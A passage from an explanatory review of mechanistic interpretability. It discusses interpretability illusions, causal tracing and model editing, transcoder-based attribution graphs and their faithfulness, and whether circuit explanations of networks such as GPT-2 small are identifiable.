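Real networks have plenty of room for this. Each neuron layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity are disconnected. In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal to avoid either the first or the second name. The original study found that a neuron layer between these two groups of heads contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used an automatic search, distributed alignment search (DAS), to find a direction in that layer that would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places, and ran the same search in the residual stream. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

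| What they patched | Neuron layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity there | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the neuron-layer direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. For the first check, the part removed was the one that the name movers ignore, because every part of the residual stream is connected to something. The search still found an effective direction in the neuron layer after the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, which is strong evidence that the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

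### The reply from Stanford

The researchers who developed DAS objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept that such directions will be common but consider them facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because unit 3 in the example fails it. The output depends only on twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so most of the direction for unit 3 counts as disconnected. Patching the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but when they patched only the connected part, the output rose to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

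This figure depends on how the direction is scaled. The remaining part of the direction is shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line it lies on, which requires a direction of length 1. The hidden units then become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so unit 3 now passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because this network has a single output and the connected part of every direction therefore lies on the same line. The example shows how the illusion arises but not whether the test detects it. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the layer outputs 768 numbers.

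Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the neuron layer made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. When they repeated the search, they got 4% for the neuron layer and 70% for the residual stream, and they take the 4% to mean that the search found nothing relevant. They consider the 46.7% misleading because a percentage change in the logit difference can be large when the model has almost no preference. This can happen, but GPT-2 small usually has a strong preference here. A 46.7% fall in the average logit difference cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 35 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a large effect for one direction in a layer that supposedly does nothing for the task.

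Their criticism of a second experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues also searched for directions that would make a model give the wrong city for a landmark, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction might only produce one particular answer.

On the IOI task, the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that the residual stream carries the position of the names and that the neuron layer carries little or nothing about it. Neither disputes the arithmetic of the dormant path. Changing the output by patching a direction still doesn't establish that the model normally uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that two real signals cancelling out in the neuron layer would also explain their results, but they consider this unlikely. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because earlier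 components can't send information past it at that position, and checking any result by other means.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Editing a model's knowledge raises the same problem. To locate a fact by causal tracing, the experimenter adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject, such as the Space Needle, so the model no longer answers "Seattle", and then restores the original activity in one place at a time. Places that bring the answer back presumably carry the fact. Meng and colleagues developed this method and used it to choose which layers to edit with ROME, their technique for changing a fact by adjusting the weights of one neuron layer.

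Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work better where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, traced each one, and edited it at various layers. At layer 6, where edits are usually made, they were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

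These percentages slightly overstate the result, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer they tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, where success varied more, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

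Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing is still valid for finding where information is during a normal run, but that a strong enough edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing the activity along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of these directions, almost none of the effect remained. ROME may therefore work by opening a dormant path, even in a layer that never stored the fact. This isn't a problem for ROME as an editing tool, since edits are meant to change the model, but a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

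A later paper, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), argues that localisation does help if researchers locate the components where knowledge enters the residual stream. It reports that edits to these components are more robust. Edits made elsewhere may fail when someone asks for the fact in a different format, and further training can restore the original answer. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because they mostly measured whether an edit changed the answer to the prompt itself, and a layer where that is easy can still be a poor place to remove a fact permanently.

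### A chip with a known design

Nobody has a full explanation of a neural network to compare such results with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, while it ran three video games, and applied standard methods from neuroscience. In one experiment they disabled each of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors in turn, as if damaging a small part of a brain, and checked whether each game still started.

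Nearly half of the transistors made no difference when disabled, and about as many were necessary for all three games. A small number were necessary for only one game. The chip's transistors form general-purpose circuits, such as those for adding numbers, and one game happened to depend on a circuit that the others didn't need. No part of the chip is dedicated to any game, so the logic of a lesion study is misleading when it implies that a transistor only Donkey Kong needs is a Donkey Kong transistor.

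Three games are a very small sample of what a processor can do, and testing more programs would have shown that some of these transistors had wider uses. But it would not have shown how the transistors form an adder, because that depends on how they work together. A single transistor may also be too small a unit to have a meaningful function.

Experiments that disable several components at once can reveal this kind of organisation. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which mice had to remember a planned movement for a short time. When the experimenters briefly silenced the relevant region on one side of the brain, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mouse had to move. Either side could evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone could not have shown this. Three experiments cover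 every combination of two sides, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs before counting larger groups.

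## Do explanations of a substitute model carry over to the original?

Nobody can test every group of components in a large model, so researchers often trace the connections in a more readable substitute. Their findings hold for the original only if the two models work the same way.

### How to build a replacement model

The neuron layers are the main obstacle. A sparse autoencoder can describe a model's activity before and after such a layer, but not how one leads to the other, because a feature's effect on thousands of neurons depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found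 them at least as sparse, accurate and readable as sparse autoencoders.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, replaced all the neuron layers of a model at once. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of neuron layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D_{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

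where $a_k$ is the activity of the features that read from layer $k$, and $D_{k \to \ell}$ converts it into a contribution to layer $\ell$. The replacement model uses these predictions instead of the neuron layers and keeps the original attention heads.

The largest substitute model for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test prompts were all ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

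### An exact match on one prompt

A substitute that is right half the time can't explain a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. If $m$ is a neuron layer, $T$ is its transcoder and $x_p$ is the layer's input on prompt $p$, the local version is

$$\tilde{m}(x) = T(x) + \big[m(x_p) - T(x_p)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the transcoder's error on this prompt, added back as a constant. When $x = x_p$, the two $T$ terms cancel and the output is exactly $m(x_p)$.

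Any substitute passes this test, however bad it is. Suppose the original layer squares its input and the transcoder doubles it. For an input of 3, the original returns 9 and the transcoder 6, so the error term is 3 and the local version also returns 9. For an input of 4, the original returns 16, but the local version, with the same error term, returns 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare their method to approximating a curve near one point, but the local version, unlike a tangent, isn't guaranteed to match the curve's slope at that point. When the input rises from 3 to 3.1, the original's output rises by 0.61 and the local version's by only 0.2.

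They also freeze where each attention head attends and the number by which the model divides the residual stream to rescale it, keeping both at their values on the prompt. With these fixed, the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. Each feature's contribution is its activity times a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt to the output. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

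In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to "Austin" that skips the Texas step.

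### How well the graphs predict the original

The substitute model automatically matches the original on the prompt itself, so informative checks involve changing something. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features in the original model. They compared these effects with the graph's predictions using rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the effects in the same order of size and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.72, which is fairly good, but the comparison ignored whether a feature raised or lowered the later one.

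Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, and compared how the internal activity responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees). They diverged further over the following layers, more in size than in direction. Larger dictionaries, which imitate the original's activity more accurately, did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Imitating the activity more accurately therefore doesn't necessarily mean representing the mechanism more accurately. They suspect that freezing the rescaling causes much of the error in size.

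Another check is how much of the graph consists of error terms, which nobody can interpret. In a graph presented as representative, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", about 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by importance, came from features or words. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt. The second figure is lower because a path counts only if it contains no error terms. For example, if 20% of the influence is lost to error terms at each step, only 64% remains after two steps.

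### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some failures occur because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the name after it. The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", not how the head found it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature that marks B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

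The graphs also omit inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph leaves them out.

Error terms can dominate on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term.

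Combining graphs from many prompts into a global account is also hard, because transcoder features, like those of sparse autoencoders, can be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The weights between features are the same for every prompt, but they are hard to use as a global account because many large weights connect features that were never active together in the study's data. Such connections may never affect the model.

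They had more success with addition, where they could examine all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and most connections made sense. Seeing every case also exposed mistakes in their feature labels. From example texts, they had labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

### The right output by a different computation

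Mechanistic unfaithfulness means that a substitute produces the right outputs by a different mechanism from the original's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example. The original network receives a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these two features per number. Olah then made one list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, 5% of the training data. The transcoder then learned an extra feature that was active on $p$ and produced the whole answer, although the original network doesn't treat $p$ specially. Training penalises active features, and for $p$ this solution needs only one, while the general solution needs three.

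The substitute gives the right output for $p$ but the wrong explanation. Suppose the special feature's activity is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$, and it contributes that amount to each of the first three outputs. For $p$ this gives the correct 1, 1, 1. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the original returns 0.9, 1, 1, while the feature gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. The second output therefore depends on the first input in the substitute, but never in the original.

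The transcoder's slopes differ from the original layer's, as the slopes of squaring and doubling do, so Olah tried penalising the difference. The special feature disappeared, though some of the other features remained slightly wrong. He presents the work as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition would add many small slopes that don't matter.

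*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a forum post that also became a conference paper, argues that cross-layer transcoders have another weakness. Its toy network receives four values, each +1 or −1. The first layer checks whether the first two differ and whether the last two differ, and the second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs using no second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph of this substitute would show one step where the original takes two. The substitute is a lookup table like the one that could replace the adding network, but it arose through training.

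This again results from the penalty, which depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. One feature that writes to two layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features, by the same arithmetic that favours absorption in sparse autoencoders.

One reader of the post cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions, so they wanted to see inputs on which the substitute gives a wrong answer. The reply was that two different methods of multiplying can give the same answer for every pair of numbers. Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a model reasons in steps or recalls a memorised answer needs a substitute that matches the model's method as well as its answers.

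The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In ordinary transcoders, which imitate one layer each, active features were spread evenly across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contributions to the output came from the first two layers. These patterns would be expected if cross-layer transcoders skipped steps, but nobody knows the true circuits in these models, and the two kinds of transcoder for Gemma came from different research groups.

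### Simplified models on new data

Substitutes can also fail on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2024) tested this with simpler substitutes that need no error term and so can run unchanged on any input. They trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. One attention head finds the bracket to close by comparing lists of numbers. The simplified version kept only the few directions along which these lists varied most.

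With four directions, the simplified model gave the same answer as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions carry coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which is enough for familiar patterns, but that new patterns require finer detail.

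Another simplification made the head attend only to the token it weighted most. This version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original was about 75% accurate. An analyst would underestimate the original model by relying on the first substitute and overestimate it by relying on the second.

They also trained larger models to predict the next character of Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. On average, simplified heads agreed with the original less often in the new languages. The clearest case, though an extreme one, was a head that helps copy names from earlier in the code. After they simplified it, the model agreed with the original on 75% of characters in such names in Java, already a poor match, and on as few as 61% in a new language. Agreement did not drop noticeably on Java code with deeper nesting, so the failure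 depends on how the new data differ from the training data.

### Descriptions in plain English

A natural-language autoencoder replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary English. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short description, and the second turns that description back into an activation. Training rewards them for reconstructing the original activation as closely as possible.

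In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstructing an activation only requires a description that identifies it. They imagine a description made up of a list of words that activate the state, such as "sorry" or "unfortunately", and a claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The second copy may need only the list. If someone replaced the claim with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction.

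For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. This percentage measures how close two lists of numbers are, and a false description can score well on it. The Anthropic researchers who developed the method deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related topic damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones. False claims also didn't become rarer during training. These results support the argument, though they don't cover claims about the model's reasoning.

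The descriptions can still lead to discoveries. In one experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the model's state at the start of a line of verse. They shifted the model's activity by the difference between the states reconstructed from the two descriptions, and the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The state evidently influences the rhyme, but the experiment doesn't confirm everything in the description, such as a claim that the state is an intention.

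The developers advise users to treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that checking is hardest in the cases where it matters most. For example, if a description suggests that a model believes it is being tested, making the test more realistic should weaken the internal state being described. But the state would also weaken if it represented only that the prompt looked artificial.

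### Interventions in the original model

The main defence of replacement models is that researchers test the hypotheses drawn from them on the original model. After tracing the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A substitute that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that don't occur, so Šekrst and Geld accept this as a much better test than reconstruction, though they add that the features still belong to the transcoder.

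The strength of the test also depends on how the researchers run it. Ameisen and colleagues hold the neuron layers at precalculated values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that point agree with the graph automatically. They usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. They also often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal activity, which may produce states that never occur in normal use. Such states can change an output through connections that the model doesn't normally use, as with the dormant path in the previous section.

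Larger studies with fewer restrictions support part of the defence. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran 44,596 swaps like the one from Texas to California in Gemma-2-2B, without freezing attention. Their program grouped and labelled features by how they responded to a few related prompts. They counted a swap as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's output.

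| What the model had to name | Pairs | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These labels clearly capture something about the original model. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for the starting point, the intermediate step and the answer, and counted only the best one. They scored random features the same way, so the comparison is fair. But strengthening features for "Sacramento" may produce "Sacramento" whether or not the model normally reaches that answer through California.

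An intervention based on an attribution graph can succeed without confirming much of the graph. The image generator FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) suppressed its feature for red together with three features that an attribution graph identified as causes. Across eight prompts of this kind, the requested colour appeared in 82.1% of images, compared with 36.2% without intervention and 56.2% when they suppressed only the feature for red. When they replaced the three features from the graph with three chosen only because they tend to be active at the same time as red, the figure was 76.7%, which was not significantly different. Suppressing the features from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images instead of 21.7%. In their graphs for image features, error terms carried 30% of the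 signal and features only 46%.

A stricter test targets a connection in the graph. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied how Qwen-3 models complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest model they traced outputs "an", and its graph suggests that features for "accountant" activate features for choosing the article. Strengthening the "accountant" features in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. This effect largely disappeared when they froze all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could act only directly. The intermediate features therefore matter in the original model too. This method can confirm a path in the graph, but it can't reveal a step the transcoder skipped.

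## Can incompatible mechanisms pass the same tests?

If two researchers propose different mechanisms for the same network and both proposals pass every test, running the same tests again won't settle which one is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data leave only one possible value for it. For example, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 can't identify either number, however often they check the sum. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation passes the tests that researchers use.

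Méloux and colleagues count only incompatible explanations, because some differences between explanations don't matter. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers usually write about "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one.

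### Circuit first or algorithm first

A researcher can find a circuit and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did for the IOI task. The researcher tests whether the circuit gives the same outputs as the full model and whether each part's activity fits its proposed role.

A researcher can also propose an algorithm and look for it in the network. This approach relies on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network.

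Take XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it works out two facts, whether at least one input is 1 ("any") and whether both are ("both"). It returns 1 if "any" is true and "both" is false. Suppose a network has two hidden units, $u$ and $v$, and outputs $u - v$, with negative results counted as 0. The hypothesis is that $u$ holds "any" and $v$ holds "both". An interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a matching change to the algorithm, tests it as follows:

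1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 1), and a source input, such as (1, 0).
2. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of "both", which is false.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but set "both" to false. "Any" is still true, so the algorithm now returns 1 instead of 0.
4. Run the network on the source and save the value of $v$, which is 0.
5. Run the network on the base, but set $v$ to 0. The output is 1 − 0 = 1, as the algorithm predicts.

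Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs of base and source for which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b \in X} \sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[A_{s \to b} = N_{s \to b}\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, and $A_{s \to b}$ and $N_{s \to b}$ are the outputs of the algorithm and the network on base $b$ after a swap from source $s$. XOR has four inputs, so there are 16 source-base pairs. The outputs agree on all 16 for both units, which gives a perfect IIA of 1.

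Interventions can reject one of two algorithms even when both compute XOR perfectly. A rival algorithm might check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and return 1 if either check succeeds. In this network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden activity, $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, so nothing in the hidden layer can represent the result of either check, and the interventions reject the rival algorithm.

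### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could check every explanation and count how many passed. One of these networks computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning its neurons logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

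The other approach tested only two candidate algorithms by trying every way of locating their variables in the network. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1, and there were 159 perfect placements, not counting those that a broader version of the same mapping already covered.

Another XOR network in the study shows how one circuit can have so many readings. Two of its neurons, here called P and Q, feed the output neuron. Their activations fall into three ranges:

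| Inputs | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is 1 | below 0.151 | above 0.987 |
| Both are 0 | 0.151 to 0.397 | 0.777 to 0.987 |
| Both are 1 | above 0.397 | below 0.777 |

Reading a neuron as a logic gate requires choosing a cutoff above which it counts as "on". With a cutoff of 0.151, P is on when the inputs match, and the output neuron reverses P. With a cutoff of 0.987, Q is on when exactly one input is 1, and the output neuron copies Q. The answer comes from a different neuron in each account, but both accounts fit every activation in the table.

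The problem is smaller than the counts suggest. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of this circuit, but many of them differ only in what a neuron would do with a combination of signals that never occurs. If readings that agree on every neuron's value for all four inputs count as one, only six remain. An interchange intervention could also distinguish "reverse P" from "copy Q". Swapping in Q's activity from another input should change the answer if the output neuron copies Q, but not if it only reverses P. The circuits have so many readings partly because this approach checks the readings only against normal runs.

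That doesn't help with the 159 placements, which had already passed every interchange intervention. Some may be harmless, since two neurons in a row can carry the same value, making either a correct location for it. But this would explain why one algorithm has several locations, not why two algorithms fit.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, excluding networks where they found none, rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had only one reading, and fewer than 2% had only one perfect placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four made no noticeable further difference. The reduction is mildly encouraging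 for large models, which have to use the same neurons for many tasks.

It's unclear how far these results extend to such models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in just its last few layers. Any working circuit in the earlier layers can be joined to each of these, so the full network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209. In pretrained language models, Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each change an answer, but nobody can list all the explanations of such a model.

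Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always settle which one is right, because many perfect circuits are equally small, and a circuit isn't wrong just because it has one more neuron than another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so no reasonable preference for simplicity could choose between them. The paper distinguishes two causes of the problem. Sometimes there is too little evidence, as when someone looks only at inputs and outputs, and restricting the kinds of explanation considered helps. In other cases, the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, and more targeted interventions are needed to show how they work together.

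### A mapping that can fit any algorithm

In the XOR example, each variable had its own unit. Larger networks may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites the hidden activity as a new list of numbers. They swap some of those numbers and convert the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}\,[\phi(h_b), \phi(h_s)]\big)$$

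where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the hidden activity on the base and the source. Distributed alignment search, the method in the dispute over dormant paths, trains $\phi$ to make the IIA as high as possible. It allows only rotations, in effect assuming that variables correspond to directions.

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that:

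- the possible inputs form a list, even an infinite one, as texts do;
- every input produces different activity in every layer;
- in every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The second assumption matters most. If every input produces different hidden activity, a complicated enough map can recover the input from that activity and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After the swap, it can set the hidden activity to whatever makes the network give the required output. The network therefore needn't implement the algorithm, because the map can do so instead. This can't happen with the two-unit XOR network, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden activity. But Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly produces different hidden activity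 for every input, if its arithmetic is exact.

They also found such maps in practice. Their algorithm for the IOI task checks whether the names in a sentence follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA and then picks a name accordingly. They aligned it with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, the IIA was perfect for models of every size with random weights, although these models can't do the task. With rotations, the IIA for the largest model came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained, and it rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did. A high IIA is therefore some evidence about what a model has learned if the map is a rotation, but it may be no evidence at all if the map is flexible.

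The flexible maps failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names absent from their training data. The maps had apparently memorised details of particular names. Routine testing on new names would have caught this, so the practical danger is smaller than the theorem might suggest.

Limiting a search to rotations can also be too strict, because it will miss any variable that the model stores in a way no rotation can isolate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks with representations of this kind, but reports no known case of a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained language model. The restriction therefore looks like a reasonable working assumption for language models.

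It still doesn't guarantee that the model uses what the search finds. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose someone then patches along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that makes a verb singular or plural. Swapping in activity from a sentence about a woman can then change "The man next to the counter is" to "The man next to the counter are". The model would appear to use gender to choose the verb form.

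This resembles the dormant path of Makelov and colleagues, except that the model normally uses the direction for singular and plural, and the patch ties it to an unrelated concept. Sutter and colleagues found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Thousands of ways to find the IOI circuit

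Researchers rarely list all the explanations that fit. They choose some settings, run a search and report one circuit. This could become a legal matter because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" (Annex IV). A provider could use a circuit to supply this, but the document would be worth much less if another competent analyst, with the same model and software, would have filed something different.

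In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often this happens with GPT-2 small on the IOI task. He registered his plan in advance and varied seven choices, including the search method, the kind of ablation, the measure of success and the random sample of prompts. Every setting came from a published implementation. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Just over half of these produced no circuit that met the threshold for inclusion, so 7,561 circuits remained.

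A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. It gave the part of the model where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late layers) and how large the circuit was (sparse, moderate or distributed). If $p_c$ is the share of circuits that led to statement $c$, the chance that two circuits led to different statements is approximately

$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

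This came to 73.2%. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. The most common statement, at 41.1%, placed the behaviour in a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, in a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale proposes that evidence should be fit to file only if the most common statement accounts for at least 80% of the defensible analyses, so this evidence falls far short.

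He then tried to find out how much of the disagreement would remain under stricter comparisons:

| Circuits compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Same size | 27.5% |
| Same size, with statements about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |
| Random circuits of the same size, with statements about layers only | 38.2% |

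Circuit size accounts for most of the disagreement. At equal sizes, the circuits the searches found agreed more often than random ones, so the searches do find something. But more than a quarter of the pairs still disagreed about where in the model the behaviour was.

Even the 27% is hard to interpret, because it averages over circuits of very different sizes. About a third of them had 10 of the model's 32,491 connections. The smallest circuits got about 51% of the prompts right, about the same as guessing between the two names, and nearly half of the pairs of 10-connection circuits disagreed. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, which involve every head and neuron layer in the model. An auditor could reasonably reject the smallest circuits for not doing the task, but Mahale doesn't report how much disagreement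 this would remove.

Mahale regards the early-layer and late-layer statements as contradictory, which they are if both are meant to locate the whole mechanism. But the known IOI circuit has several steps and ends with the name movers in late layers. A tiny circuit might capture only the last steps, while a large one includes more of the early ones. Each statement could then be true of part of the mechanism, but someone who read only one in a technical file would get the wrong idea of the whole.

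The study covers only one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when he published. For now, the study is good evidence that a single circuit found with current tools is a poor basis for a legal document, but much weaker evidence that more careful analysts would disagree with each other.

### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits can also look different but compute the same thing because they share every important part. Makou and colleagues tested this with 75 circuits from their five copying models, which had to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They searched for circuits separately with rare tokens, common tokens and several groups in between, and repeated each search three times with new data.

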